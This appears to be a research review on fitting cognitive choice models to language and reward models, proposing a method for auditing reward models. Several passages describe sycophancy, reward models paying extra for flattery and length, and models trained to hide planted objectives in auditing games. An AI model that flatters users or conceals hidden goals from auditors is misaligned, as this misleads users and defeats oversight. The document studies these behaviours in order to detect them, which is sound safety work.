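Da Pelo and colleagues criticise what they call the ascription fallacy, the inference that a system works like a person because it produces similar outputs. They gave five general language models a description of a task from Centaur's training data, in which people make two choices in a row to find a reward. Without further training, the models predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. However, they estimated the models' probabilities from 150 repeated answers to each question, at a setting that removes most of the randomness, while Centaur's score came directly from its probabilities. They therefore call the comparison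 descriptive. Even a fair comparison would show only that predicting people well on this task doesn't require special training, and would not explain how any of the models do it.

Da Pelo and colleagues also score Centaur against a list of mechanisms that people are thought to use in the task. They conclude that it doesn't learn from feedback, because its parameters stay fixed while it makes predictions. This conclusion seems premature, since a recurrent network with fixed parameters can keep a running estimate of each reward in its internal state and update it after every outcome, much as Q-learning does. Centaur might do something similar with the past rewards in its input. Researchers could test this by finding activations that seem to hold such an estimate, changing them, and checking whether Centaur's next prediction shifts by the amount Q-learning implies.

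## What has this kind of analysis found in language models and reward models?

Researchers can fit cognitive models to the choices language models make between possible answers, even though most language models are not built to predict people's decisions. Murthy and colleagues have taken this approach furthest, with their model of polite speech.

### Telling a friend about a bad cake

In the example of a friend's one-star cake, the eight phrases are four descriptive words and their negations (such as "not amazing"). In the model, which Erica Yoon and colleagues built to explain people's choices, the utility of a phrase u is

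U(u) = ω(inf) × ln P(s | u) + ω(soc) × E[stars | u] + ω(pre) × ln P(φ | u)

The three weights add up to 1. The informational weight, ω(inf), rewards phrases from which a listener would infer the true rating, s. The social weight, ω(soc), rewards phrases that make the listener expect more stars, on the assumption that people enjoy hearing that their cake was good. The presentational weight, ω(pre), rewards phrases that give the desired impression of the speaker, φ, which runs from 0 (wants only to be kind) to 1 (wants only to be informative). A softmax turns the utilities into probabilities, with α playing the same role as η.

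The table shows a worked example with three phrases for the one-star cake, weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and α = 4. All the inputs are invented.

| Phrase | P(one star) | Expected stars | P(desired φ) | Utility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "terrible" | 0.80 | 1.2 | 0.10 | −0.77 | 0.21 |
| "not amazing" | 0.25 | 2.4 | 0.40 | −0.44 | 0.77 |
| "good" | 0.02 | 4.2 | 0.20 | −1.37 | 0.02 |

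A speaker would say "terrible" if they cared only about information and "good" if they cared only about kindness. "Not amazing" is the best choice here because it serves all the speaker's goals tolerably well. Yoon and colleagues found that people who were trying to be both informative and kind did tend to use indirect phrases like this for bad work.

To fit the cognitive model to a language model, Murthy and colleagues first measured how the language model interpreted each phrase. For each phrase and rating, they asked it 52 times whether the speaker thought the cake was, for example, "not amazing", and used the share of yes answers as the measure. They then had it choose phrases in 13 scenarios with ten combinations of names, and used 80% of these choices to estimate the weights, φ and α. They used Bayesian estimation, starting with all parameter values equally likely and calculating how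 plausible each combination was given the choices.

### Reasoning effort, people and sycophancy

Murthy and colleagues fitted the model to language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all released in 2024 or 2025. Models that reasoned in text before answering chose phrases that made the speaker look more concerned with information than models that didn't. Their φ was higher by 0.23 with a low reasoning budget and by 0.21 with a medium one. The informational weight was also higher with reasoning for the Anthropic and OpenAI models, but not significantly so for Google's.

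However, the comparison used different models with and without reasoning, so other changes between versions could explain the difference. For Anthropic, for example, it was between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The comparison between low and medium budgets kept the model fixed, and φ did not differ significantly.

The researchers also told the models to be informative, to make the listener feel good, or to do both, as Yoon and colleagues had told their participants. People's φ was 0.49 when they tried to be informative and 0.37 when they tried to be kind. The language models' φ shifted much further in both directions. Their informational weights changed across the three goals in much the same way as people's, but their social and presentational weights did not.

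These comparisons with people are rough because the rating scales differ. The human study used zero to three hearts, so the kindest phrase could raise the listener's expected rating by at most 3, compared with 4 on the star scale. The same behavior would therefore correspond to a smaller social weight on the star scale. The informational and social weights also have different units, since one multiplies a log probability and the other a number of stars, so a higher informational weight doesn't mean that a model puts information before kindness. Comparing the same weight across language models is safer.

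Murthy and colleagues expected sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of the truth, to show up as a low φ, a high presentational weight, and low informational and social weights. These values describe a speaker who wants to seem kind without being kind or informative. The researchers found this pattern when they told the models to make someone feel good rather than give informative feedback, and it became most pronounced between no reasoning and a low reasoning budget.

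This is weak evidence that the fit can detect sycophancy, because the models were following an instruction to flatter. The low social weight is also a little suspicious. A speaker who wants to look kind and one who wants to be kind will often choose the same phrases, so the low weight may be a case of mimicry. The researchers acknowledge that reliable estimates can be difficult with a model this complex. They suggest applying the cognitive model to language models deliberately trained to be sycophantic, which would be a much better test.

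### Following the weights through training

Murthy and colleagues also trained language models and refitted the polite-speech model at regular intervals during training. Their eight runs covered every combination of two starting models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct), two feedback sets and two training methods. The feedback sets were UltraFeedback, which contains AI-generated judgments that emphasise truthfulness, honesty and following instructions, and HH-RLHF, which contains human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. The training methods were direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model directly on the comparisons in the feedback set, and proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains it to produce responses that a separate reward model scores highly.

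The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. As one would expect, UltraFeedback led to higher informational weights and lower social weights than HH-RLHF. But the starting model mattered more than the feedback dataset. Qwen had a higher informational weight and a lower presentational weight than Llama with every feedback dataset and method, and the two models did not converge with more training. The main exception was φ, which settled near 0.7 in all four PPO runs.

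The researchers attribute the lasting difference to the base model and its pretraining data, the text from which a language model first learns. Their experiment can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of the developers' own instruction training, which both starting models had already been through. Each run also made only one pass through the feedback, and ArmoRM, the reward model used in PPO, had been trained on parts of both feedback sets, which may have made the runs more alike.

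None of these weights describes ArmoRM. Murthy and colleagues fitted the polite-speech model to what the trained language models chose, and never to the reward model's scores. The difference matters because a language model's choices also depend on where it started. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the standard formula for the result of training on a reward r:

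P(after) ∝ P(before) × exp(βr)

where β sets how strongly the reward counts. Suppose βr is 1 higher for "not amazing" than for "good". A language model that started out choosing "not amazing" 40% of the time, and "good" otherwise, would end up choosing it 64% of the time. One that started at 10% would end at 23%. Identical rewards would leave the two models preferring different phrases, so a cognitive model fitted to either one would give a misleading picture of the reward.

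### Gambles and dilemmas

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* fitted theories of risk to nine language models, and prospect theory described the choices of eight of them better than the alternatives did. But the models showed little loss aversion. Estimates of their loss-aversion parameter λ ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, while estimates for people are typically around 2. If we ignore the curvature of utility, a person with λ = 2 would accept a chance of losing $100 only if they had an equal chance of winning at least $200, while a model with λ = 1 would accept it for an equal chance of winning $100.

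*Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that neither expected utility theory nor cumulative prospect theory captured the risk preferences of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small open model from Google. However, it tested prospect theory with only one fixed pair of parameter values, and others might have done better. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates how much each of nine factors, such as age or crossing illegally, changes a language model's choices in moral dilemmas on average, and measures how far these averages are from the human ones. These studies concern language models' own choices, so they don't show how a reward model would score the same options.

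### Scoring every one-word answer

A reward model is in one respect easier to probe than a language model, because it scores any response it is given. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score every possible single-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes, and there are about 128,000 or 256,000 of them, depending on the model. Nine of the ten reward models were from the top twenty on RewardBench, a public ranking of reward models.

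The models disagreed a lot, even when they came from the same developer. One gave its highest scores to "love" and its lowest to slurs and words for violence. Another scored "freedom" highest, and most of its lowest scores went to fragments of computer code. The researchers also had the models score thousands of things, people and concepts that visitors to the website EloEverything had ranked by choosing between pairs. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the human ranking. Ignoring ties, two reward models put a random pair of items in the same order about 78% of the time, and a reward model agreed with the human ranking about 65% of the time. The website's visitors are not a representative sample, so the agreement between reward models is more informative.

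Framing also affected the scores. When the question asked for the best or greatest thing, scores varied more among positive words than among negative ones, and when it asked for the worst thing, the pattern tended to reverse. Christian and colleagues compare this to people who focus on attractions when choosing a holiday and on drawbacks when cancelling one. But "love" and "friendship" are both wrong answers to a question about the worst thing, so there is little reason for a reward model to score them differently. The human effect is interesting because people can prefer and cancel the same holiday. To find something similar in a reward model, researchers would have to test the same two options under both questions and check whether the same option scores higher each time.

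The reward models also tended to give higher scores to common words. This might be because common words are often positive, so the researchers controlled for how positive each word was. The effect then remained significant in only two of the ten models for "best" and five for "greatest", but in eight for "worst". The researchers liken this preference to the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like what they see often, and suspect that it comes from the language models the reward models are built on. Common words may also score higher because they are often more natural answers to a simple question.

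More worryingly, some models gave very low scores to words for identity groups. "Black people" ranked about 203rd out of more than 7,000 items in the human data, but 6,591st on average in the reward models. "Homosexuals" was among the lowest-scoring tokens for one model. The researchers suspect that these words appear disproportionately often in responses that annotators rejected as harmful. A search for longer answers supports this explanation for one model, where "Jews" appeared in some of the lowest-scoring answers to both the "greatest" and the "worst" question. Low scores on both questions suggest that the model penalises any mention of the group, because a model that had learned to dislike the group should score it highly as the worst thing. Such a penalty could still teach a language model to avoid the subject even when it is appropriate.

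### Values inherited from the base model

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. Christian and colleagues (2026) tested whether the reward model keeps some of that language model's values. They used two word lists compiled by psychologists. One covers the "Big Two" dimensions, agency (words about individual achievement, such as "success") and communion (words about relationships, such as "friends"). The other covers five moral foundations: authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity.

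Ten reward models, some built on Llama and others on Gemma, ranked words as answers to 54 versions of the "best thing" and "worst thing" questions. For the "best thing", the Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the "worst thing", as expected if the models differ in values. The average differences were between 0.40 and 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d). With normally distributed data, a random draw from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

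Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, the Llama models had more communion words than agency words (3.67 against 2.33 on average), so it would be too strong to say that they prefer agency. The Gemma models had five communion words and no agency words. Among the moral foundations, only care showed the expected reversal in the order of the two groups when the question changed from the best thing to the worst. For authority, loyalty and sanctity words, the order stayed the same, which is hard to read as a moral preference.

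The evidence that the difference comes from pretraining is stronger. Gemma and Llama themselves showed the same split in how likely they were to produce the words, even before instruction training. The researchers then trained reward models from both, using identical data and settings. The gap between these reward models narrowed early in training but stopped closing about a third of the way through. Roughly 100,000 comparisons were enough to remove most of it. However, reward models built on Qwen favoured communion even more than Gemma's did, and their gap with Llama's persisted at the largest amount of data tested. This work partly covers what the training study by Murthy and colleagues left out, because it examines reward models directly and traces the difference to pretraining.

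Neither of these studies fits a cognitive model. They show which words score highly, but not how a reward model weighs two considerations that conflict within one response. One-word answers also differ from the long responses that developers train reward models on. Comparisons between long responses probably contain little information about whether "love" should score higher than "freedom", which may be why the base model's preference remains after training.

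### Looking for preferences inside the network

In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) presented MRMBench, a benchmark that uses probing classifiers to test whether a reward model's internal activations reveal if a response is harmless, helpful, correct, coherent, complex or verbose. On the easier version, with two categories per dimension, the classifiers for one of the best reward models averaged 79.6% accuracy, compared with 75.2% for a baseline built on the same language model. No reward model did well on every dimension.

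Some of these scores are less impressive than they seem. Five quite different reward models have the same 90.9% accuracy on complexity, which would happen if their classifiers gave every response the most common label. In that case, the score would not measure anything about the reward models.

Belinkov's warning that a probing classifier can detect information a model doesn't use also applies to reward models. The reward is a weighted sum of the final activations. Suppose there were only two activations, one tracking correctness with a weight of 1 and the other tracking length with a weight of 0. A classifier could predict length perfectly from the activations, although length would have no effect on the reward.

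The benchmark may still be useful for choosing a reward model. Huo and colleagues trained ten reward models and used each to train a language model. On each dimension, the classifiers' accuracy had a correlation above 0.8 with the language models' performance. But the reward models differed mainly in how much data they had learned from, so more data could have improved both accuracy and performance.

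### Rewards that are readable from the start

Another option is to replace the reward model with one that people can read. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, turned the document in which Anthropic describes how its Claude models should behave into a rubric of 329 items, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. A language model scores each response on the items, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores:

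r = Σ βₖ × scoreₖ

The researchers used 89 of the items and estimated the weights from rankings by the same language model they were going to train. This resembles how Peterson and colleagues built theories of gambling into their networks.

For Gemma 3 12B, the estimated weight on sycophancy was positive, even though the model had been told to rank responses according to the document, which discourages sycophancy. A conventional reward model could contain the same incentive without anybody noticing, but here the researchers could see it and change it. They measured sycophancy as the difference between a model's ratings of the same text when the user said they liked it and when they said they disliked it. Penalising the sycophancy item reduced this gap substantially, including for kinds of text left out of training.

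Each weight describes the effect of one item while all the others stay the same. Because the 89 items overlap, a single weight can be as hard to interpret as the 211 weights in the final Moral Machine theory. The change in behaviour is therefore better evidence than the weight.

Gaebler and colleagues also compared rubric rewards with conventional, black-box reward models on biased data. They altered a growing share of preference labels to favour job recommendations that fit gender stereotypes. Language models trained with the black-box rewards increasingly made stereotyped recommendations, for films as well as jobs, while those trained with the rubric rewards changed little. The rubric has an item for treating people differently because of their gender, but none that could favour differences that fit the stereotypes, so the rubric reward had almost no way to learn the bias.

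The rubric gets that protection by leaving things out, which would also stop it from learning a legitimate preference that nobody had thought to include. The rubric also doesn't explain any existing reward model. On questions about helpfulness and harm, the rubric rewards for two of the three language models agreed with established reward models about as often as those reward models agreed with each other, but agreement was lower elsewhere. Low agreement might mean that the rubric avoids the established models' mistakes or that it misses things they have learned.

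### How many direct precedents are there?

There appear to be no published studies that fit prospect theory, a model of moral choice or any other cognitive model to a reward model's scores. Six searches of the preprint server arXiv found none, though such work could exist elsewhere, including inside companies.

*SEAL* (2024) comes closest to this kind of analysis. It labels responses for features that developers want to reward and features that a reward model may have picked up by accident, then regresses the reward scores on these labels. Each coefficient is the number of points a feature adds when the others stay the same. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a coefficient of 0.5 would mean that a response with the feature beats an otherwise identical one about 62% of the time. The regression doesn't use a theory of how people combine features, and a plain sum of yes-or-no labels can't represent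 diminishing sensitivity, loss aversion or a principle that applies only when two particular kinds of response compete.

*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) also uses a weighted sum of features. It estimates how many different reward functions fit the evidence and then tries to narrow them down, rather than settling on one set of weights. That would be useful in any audit, but the paper's features have no psychological meaning either.

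Several other studies use psychological theories to build rewards or training methods rather than to examine existing ones. *KTO* (2024) bases a training objective for language models on prospect theory's value function, including loss aversion, but leaves out probability weighting because people never see the full range of responses a model might give. *Humanline* (2025) restores the weighting on the grounds that people misperceive how likely a model is to produce a given response. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) represents each annotator's reward as a weighted sum of six moral foundations.

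*Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026), which concerns robots, gives the clearest reason to want a direct fit. If people overweight rare accidents and the learning method assumes expected utility, the learned reward may overstate how bad people think an accident is, because the method has no other way to represent their caution. Cumulative prospect theory can separate how bad people think an accident is from how much weight they give its probability. The study hasn't yet tested this with human participants, and it builds the theory into the learning method, so it doesn't show whether the distinction can be recovered from an existing reward model.

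## How would a reward model be audited with a choice model?

An audit of a reward model could use most of the methods developed for gambles and dilemmas, but it would treat the model's errors differently. Agrawal and colleagues used their network to study people, so its mistakes were of no interest in themselves. An audit studies the reward model itself and aims to find scores that every annotator would reject, because even those scores affect what a language model learns.

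Fidelity to the reward model therefore comes before accuracy about human preferences. If a reward model gives extra points for flattery, a good theory of it has to include those points, even if the annotators disliked flattery. Deciding whether the points are justified is a separate task that requires human judgments or a statement of what the developers wanted.

Auditors also have an advantage over psychologists, because a reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time, while people give different answers to the same question. The residual between a theory and a score therefore contains no sampling noise. An auditor can score as many texts as the available compute allows, though the hard part is choosing them.

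*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of texts can matter. One of its prompts asked for a winner at Wimbledon 2019, which has several correct answers. One reward model gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 points and Robert Farah −19.3, although both had won titles. Jack Sock, who hadn't, got −18.8. An auditor who compared only Farah with Sock might conclude that the model rewards errors. Using many versions of each kind of answer reduces this risk. If the scores of equivalent answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, a comparison between two single texts has a typical error of 2.8 points, and averaging 50 versions of each reduces it to 0.4. This error is a form of sampling noise, because the texts are a sample of the possible answers.

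### What the scores can reveal

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so we could add 5 points to the score of every response to one prompt and subtract 3 from the score of every response to another without changing any predicted choice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives a small example about replacing an engine. The method recovers every difference in reward between keeping and replacing the engine, but the reward level is off by 0.76 for low-mileage engines and by 0.10 for high-mileage ones. More comparisons of the same kind would not correct these errors.

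An auditor therefore can't conclude that a response with 4 points is better than a 2-point response to another prompt. The auditor also can't measure the effect of a feature of the prompt alone, such as whether the user has stated an opinion, because it cancels out of every comparison. But a stated opinion can change how many points a response gets for flattery, and this effect doesn't cancel out.

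Giving each response a single score also forces the rankings to be consistent. Like Cousins and colleagues' model of kidney choices, a reward model that does this can't represent a bonus that depends on the competing option. Only a model that reads both responses together can represent such effects.

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, studied models that do read both, and their study is the closest published relative of the audit described here. They had 21 language models choose between the responses in 50,013 pairs and also judge which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity or detail. For each judge, they then fitted

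P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + Σ wₖdₖ)))

where dₖ records which response has more of attribute k, wₖ is the weight of that attribute and b is a constant. The weights predicted about 82% of choices. Fitting them to different halves of the data gave nearly the same results (reliabilities of 0.91 to 0.99), while the weights of different judges had an average correlation of only 0.61. Some language models favour whichever response they read first, so Cao and colleagues asked about each attribute in both orders. They stress that the weights describe a judge's behaviour, not its internal computation.

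### The procedure

Market researchers have long used a similar method called conjoint analysis. As *Your Reviews Replicate You* (2026) describes it, they break a product down into attributes, have respondents choose between pairs of hypothetical products, and estimate how much each attribute contributes to a product's value. For a reward model, the steps would be:

1. State a value theory, which lists the attributes that might affect the score and gives a formula for combining them.
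2. For each prompt, write responses that vary the attributes independently, with several wordings of each combination.
3. Score the responses and calculate the differences within each prompt.
4. Fit the theory's weights to these differences.
5. Find the largest residuals, work out what those cases have in common, and revise the theory.
6. Without refitting the weights, test the theory on new prompts and on responses optimised to score highly.

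The simplest theory is a weighted sum:

r(x, y) = c(x) + Σ wₖaₖ(y)

Here r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, aₖ(y) is the amount of attribute k in the response, and c(x) is a prompt-specific constant that cancels out in step 3. Because the scores are numbers rather than choices, ordinary linear regression is enough to estimate the weights.

It is better to measure the residuals in points than in probabilities. Raising a lead from 5 points to 7 can matter a great deal in training, but it only changes the predicted probability from 0.993 to 0.999. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that two reward models can rank every pair of responses identically and still produce different language models, because training depends on the size of the scores.

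Writing responses specifically for the audit takes a lot of work, but existing test sets are a poor substitute. *UNMASK* (2026) examined RewardBench 2, a public benchmark for reward models, and found that superficial features often predicted which response was labeled better. In one subset these features were mainly length and formatting, and in the safety subset they included apologetic refusals. If the correct answers in a test set are 200 words longer on average, their higher scores might be due to correctness, length or both.

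### An invented example

Suppose an auditor starts with three attributes: whether an answer is correct, whether it flatters the user, and its length. Half of the test prompts include the user's opinion, and the regression gives these invented weights:

- correctness: 1.8 points
- flattery: 0.9 points
- each extra 100 words: 0.3 points

Length, sycophancy and overconfidence are realistic attributes to include in the audit, because *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that problems with all three persist in five strong reward models.

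For example, a flattering, wrong answer that is 400 words longer than a plain, correct one gains 0.9 points for flattery and 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 points for length, and loses 1.8 points for being wrong. Neither gain alone would offset the loss, but together they put the wrong answer 0.3 points ahead, so the theory predicts that it wins 57% of comparisons.

The auditor then looks at the residuals. The table shows invented scores for two prompts.

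| Response | User has stated an opinion | User has not |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, plain | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Wrong, flattering | 3.6 | −0.8 |
| Correct, plain | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| Correct, flattering | 5.4 | 1.0 |
| Wrong, flattering, 400 words longer | 4.8 | 0.4 |

Flattery adds 1.6 points when the user has stated an opinion and only 0.2 when the user has not. A theory with a single weight for flattery has to compromise on 0.9, so it is off by 0.7 points in opposite directions. When the auditor sorts the cases by residual, flattering answers to opinionated users collect at one end and flattering answers to everybody else at the other. The revised theory adds an interaction:

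r = c(x) + 1.8 × correct + 0.2 × flattery + 1.4 × flattery × opinion + 0.3 × (words/100)

It predicts that the long, flattering, wrong answer beats the plain, correct one 73% of the time if the user has stated an opinion and 40% of the time otherwise. The original 57% was too low in the first case and too high in the second, where the correct answer wins more often. Developers could use this result to decide what data to collect, for example by adding more comparisons in which a user with a firm opinion receives an unflattering correct answer.

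The original weight also depended on the auditor's choice of prompts. If 80% of them had included an opinion, the regression would have given flattery a weight of 0.8 × 1.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 1.32 for the same reward model. Lamparth and colleagues make the general point that such weights describe a reward model together with a set of test cases. Adding the missing interaction removes this dependence, but an auditor can rarely be sure that no others remain.

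### What can go wrong

Attributes can be hard to separate even in specially written responses. If the users who state opinions in the test prompts are always wrong, every correct answer also contradicts the user, and the weight for correctness will also reflect any penalty for disagreement. The auditor also needs prompts in which the user is right.

Having a language model rewrite responses creates a similar problem, because it tends to change more than it should. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *RATE* with film reviews. They added typos to the reviews that began with a vowel, then tried to measure the effect of the opening vowel, which should be close to zero. One of these reviews scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6, so the vowel appeared to lower the score by 2 points. They then had GPT-4o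 rewrite the new version to begin with a vowel again. It still scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewritten versions correctly gives an effect of zero. This method works if the unintended changes are similar in both directions and don't interact with the attribute being measured. For several leading reward models, comparisons without rewriting gave much larger effects of length than this method did.

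An auditor can also mistake the annotators' noise for their values. Suppose 95% of attentive annotators prefer a correct answer to a wrong one, and 60% prefer a friendly tone to a neutral one, which correspond to differences of 2.94 and 0.41 points. If 27.6% of annotators guess, the estimate for the online gamblers in choices13k, the percentages fall to 83% and 57%, and the differences to 1.56 and 0.29 points. Correctness is then worth about five times as much as friendliness instead of seven. The auditor would measure the reward model's weights correctly, but those weights would understate how much attentive annotators care about correctness. If the original comparisons are available, the auditor can fit the value theory to them with a guessing parameter and see whether the ratio changes.

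Besides guessing, annotators' training and the wording of the question can affect the weights. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, had people compare short stretches of play in a simple driving game. Training people to judge in a particular way changed the preferences they expressed, even though the game's rewards stayed the same. Rewording the question also changed them in some settings. Annotators may also disagree. Oprea and Bâra (2026) point out in *Preference learning in shades of gray* that each comparison records only which response was chosen. If half of the annotators like cautious refusals and the other half dislike them equally strongly, the reward model may give refusals a weight near zero, which fits neither group.

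A theory of human choice may not suit a reward model. Under diminishing sensitivity, each extra unit adds less than the one before, but a reward model's scores might rise with length up to 300 words and then fall. To check the theory's form, the auditor can fit an unconstrained network to the same attributes, as Peterson and colleagues did with gambles. If the network predicts new scores no better than the theory, but responses with the same attributes still get very different scores, some attributes are probably missing. Recovery tests are as necessary here as with human choices.

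To look for missing attributes, He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a language model to read two scored responses and suggest behaviours that might explain the gap, such as giving a concrete example. They tested each suggestion by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. A suggestion passed if the first score rose and the second fell. If the rewriter just polished both responses, both scores would tend to rise and the suggestion would fail. For one reward model, 48% of the best explainer's suggestions passed in both directions, compared with 36% of GPT-4o's. Because more than half failed, an auditor shouldn't accept a plausible suggestion without this kind of test.

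The hardest failures to find are those with rare triggers that never occur in the test responses. A reward model might add 5 points whenever a Spanish answer mentions a colour, and no analysis of English answers would reveal it. Optimising responses for a high score can help find triggers that raise the score. For example, a language model could write 64 responses to each new prompt, and the auditor could keep the one with the highest score. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) uses the reward model more directly, to steer the search towards responses that it scores wrongly.

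The winning responses will usually score higher than the theory predicts, even if the theory is equally good for all responses, because picking the highest score also favours large positive residuals. If the theory rates all 64 responses equally and the residuals are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, the winner's residual will average about 2.3 points. The auditor should therefore look for features that the winners share and the other responses lack. Optimisation also won't find a Spanish trigger if all the prompts lead to English answers.

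Developers also need optimised responses to check whether a correction has worked. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model on a reward model's scores with a penalty for length. The average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy. They prove that no measurement on a fixed set of test responses can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the problem elsewhere, because the correction's effect also depends on the language model being trained. They recommend testing with at least two language models and tracking the length, confidence and sycophancy of their responses.

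### Testing the audit on planted biases

An auditor who finds a flattery bias in a real reward model can't easily tell what else the audit missed. Planting a known bias gives the auditor an answer to check against. The best-known example is an auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, which *Diff Mining* (2026) describes. They trained a language model to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, such as that they prefer recipes containing chocolate, and then trained it to hide those beliefs. Researchers tried to discover the model's hidden objectives. Because the biases were in a language model rather than a reward model, the game doesn't show how well anyone can audit a reward model's scores.

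*Diff Mining* looks for hidden behaviour by comparing a model's word predictions before and after such training, and its findings depended on the text used. With Spanish or multilingual text, the comparison revealed colour words, which matched a planted belief that reward models favour colour words in Spanish responses. With mathematics problems, it revealed a different belief, about writing probabilities as odds. The results of a reward model audit would also depend on the prompts used.

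Researchers could plant the bias from the invented example in a reward model by adding training pairs whose responses differ only in flattery. They would label the flattering response as the winner 83% of the time when the user has stated an opinion and 55% of the time otherwise, which corresponds to 1.6 and 0.2 points. Training may not reproduce these values exactly, so the researchers would have to measure the planted effect directly before giving the reward model to an auditor who doesn't know what they planted. The auditor should also receive reward models without a planted bias, because otherwise an auditor who always reports flattery would appear to succeed.

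Researchers should test the audit on several biases planted in different ways, because how a bias is planted affects how easy it is to find. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Models trained on documents describing the behaviour were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations of it. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that, among language models with a planted gender bias, one interpretability tool recovered less about the bias from those that kept more of their original chat quality (a correlation of −0.40). An audit that has succeeded only on clumsily altered reward models may fail on a realistic one. Researchers should also plant some biases that depend on a combination of features and some that appear only under rare conditions, since a bias that always adds the same number of points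 is the easiest kind to find with a weighted sum.

### Perturbation tests

A reward model can also be audited without a value theory. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) takes pairs with a known better response and tests whether a reward model becomes less confident about them after changes that shouldn't matter. Five of the ten changes affect the prompt, such as adding typos or an irrelevant web link. The other five affect the responses, such as substituting synonyms, adding length or translating the text.

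Confidence is the Bradley-Terry probability that the better response wins. For each change, Zang and colleagues divide the average drop in confidence by the standard deviation of the drops, so an average drop of 0.06 with a standard deviation of 0.2 gives an effect size of 0.3. To judge whether chance could explain the result, they randomly flip the signs of the drops many times and count how often the flipped data produce an effect as strong. They also correct for testing ten changes, because some could otherwise look harmful by chance.

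Zang and colleagues tested 26 reward models and say that 21 failed on both kinds of change, but their table of chat results shows at least one significant drop for 22 models and drops of both kinds for 15. Synonyms and translation caused the most trouble.

These tests can expose weaknesses that no auditor would have included in a theory, but they can miss a constant bias because Zang and colleagues alter both responses in a pair. In the invented example, making both answers 100 words longer adds 0.3 points to each score, so the reward model's confidence stays the same and the test misses the bias toward length. Fitting a choice model would reveal this bias, because the auditor varies the length of one response at a time.

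Zang and colleagues also trained language models with ten of the reward models. Reward models with larger drops in confidence tended to produce language models that did worse when trained with similar perturbations than when trained on clean data (a rank correlation of −0.881). But they had deliberately picked five reward models with small drops and five with large ones, which tends to make a correlation stronger than it would be in a typical selection. No comparable evidence exists yet for weights from a choice model.

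### Reward models that can reject every response

Some of the limits on what an audit can find come from the data used to train reward models. Annotators usually have to pick a winner even when both responses are bad. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, let them reject all the responses, which economists call choosing the outside option. They set the score of rejection to 0, and the probability of choosing response i becomes

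P(i) = exp(Rᵢ) / (1 + Σ exp(Rⱼ))

where the sum covers all the responses and the 1 represents rejection, since exp(0) = 1. Suppose two responses score −1 and −2. The ordinary formula predicts that the better one wins 73% of the time. With the outside option, annotators choose it 24% of the time, choose the other 9% of the time and reject both 67% of the time.

The scores now have a meaningful zero, above which annotators would choose the response over rejection more often than not. An auditor could therefore study what makes a response acceptable as well as what makes it better than another. The effect of a user stating an opinion cancels out of ordinary comparisons, but an auditor could now measure it if annotators rejected more responses when users had stated one. Scores for different prompts would still not be on a single scale of quality, because annotators may demand more from a medical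 answer than from a poem.

In an experiment with film reviews, Rho and Lee used these scores to decide when a system should decline to answer. The system gave 70% fewer unacceptable responses than it would have by always returning the highest-scoring response.

Their formula assumes that adding a response doesn't change the ratio between the probabilities of the existing options. If we add an exact copy of the response that scored −1, the formula predicts that rejections fall from 67% to 53%, although the copy offers annotators nothing new. Rho and Lee accept the assumption as an approximation and say that tasks with similar alternatives would need a more complex model.

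An auditor can't add the outside option to an existing reward model, because ordinary comparisons contain no information about where zero should be on the reward scale. But some of the necessary data may already exist, because annotators for the public dataset HelpSteer2-Preference could mark both responses as invalid. Its developers removed those cases before training.
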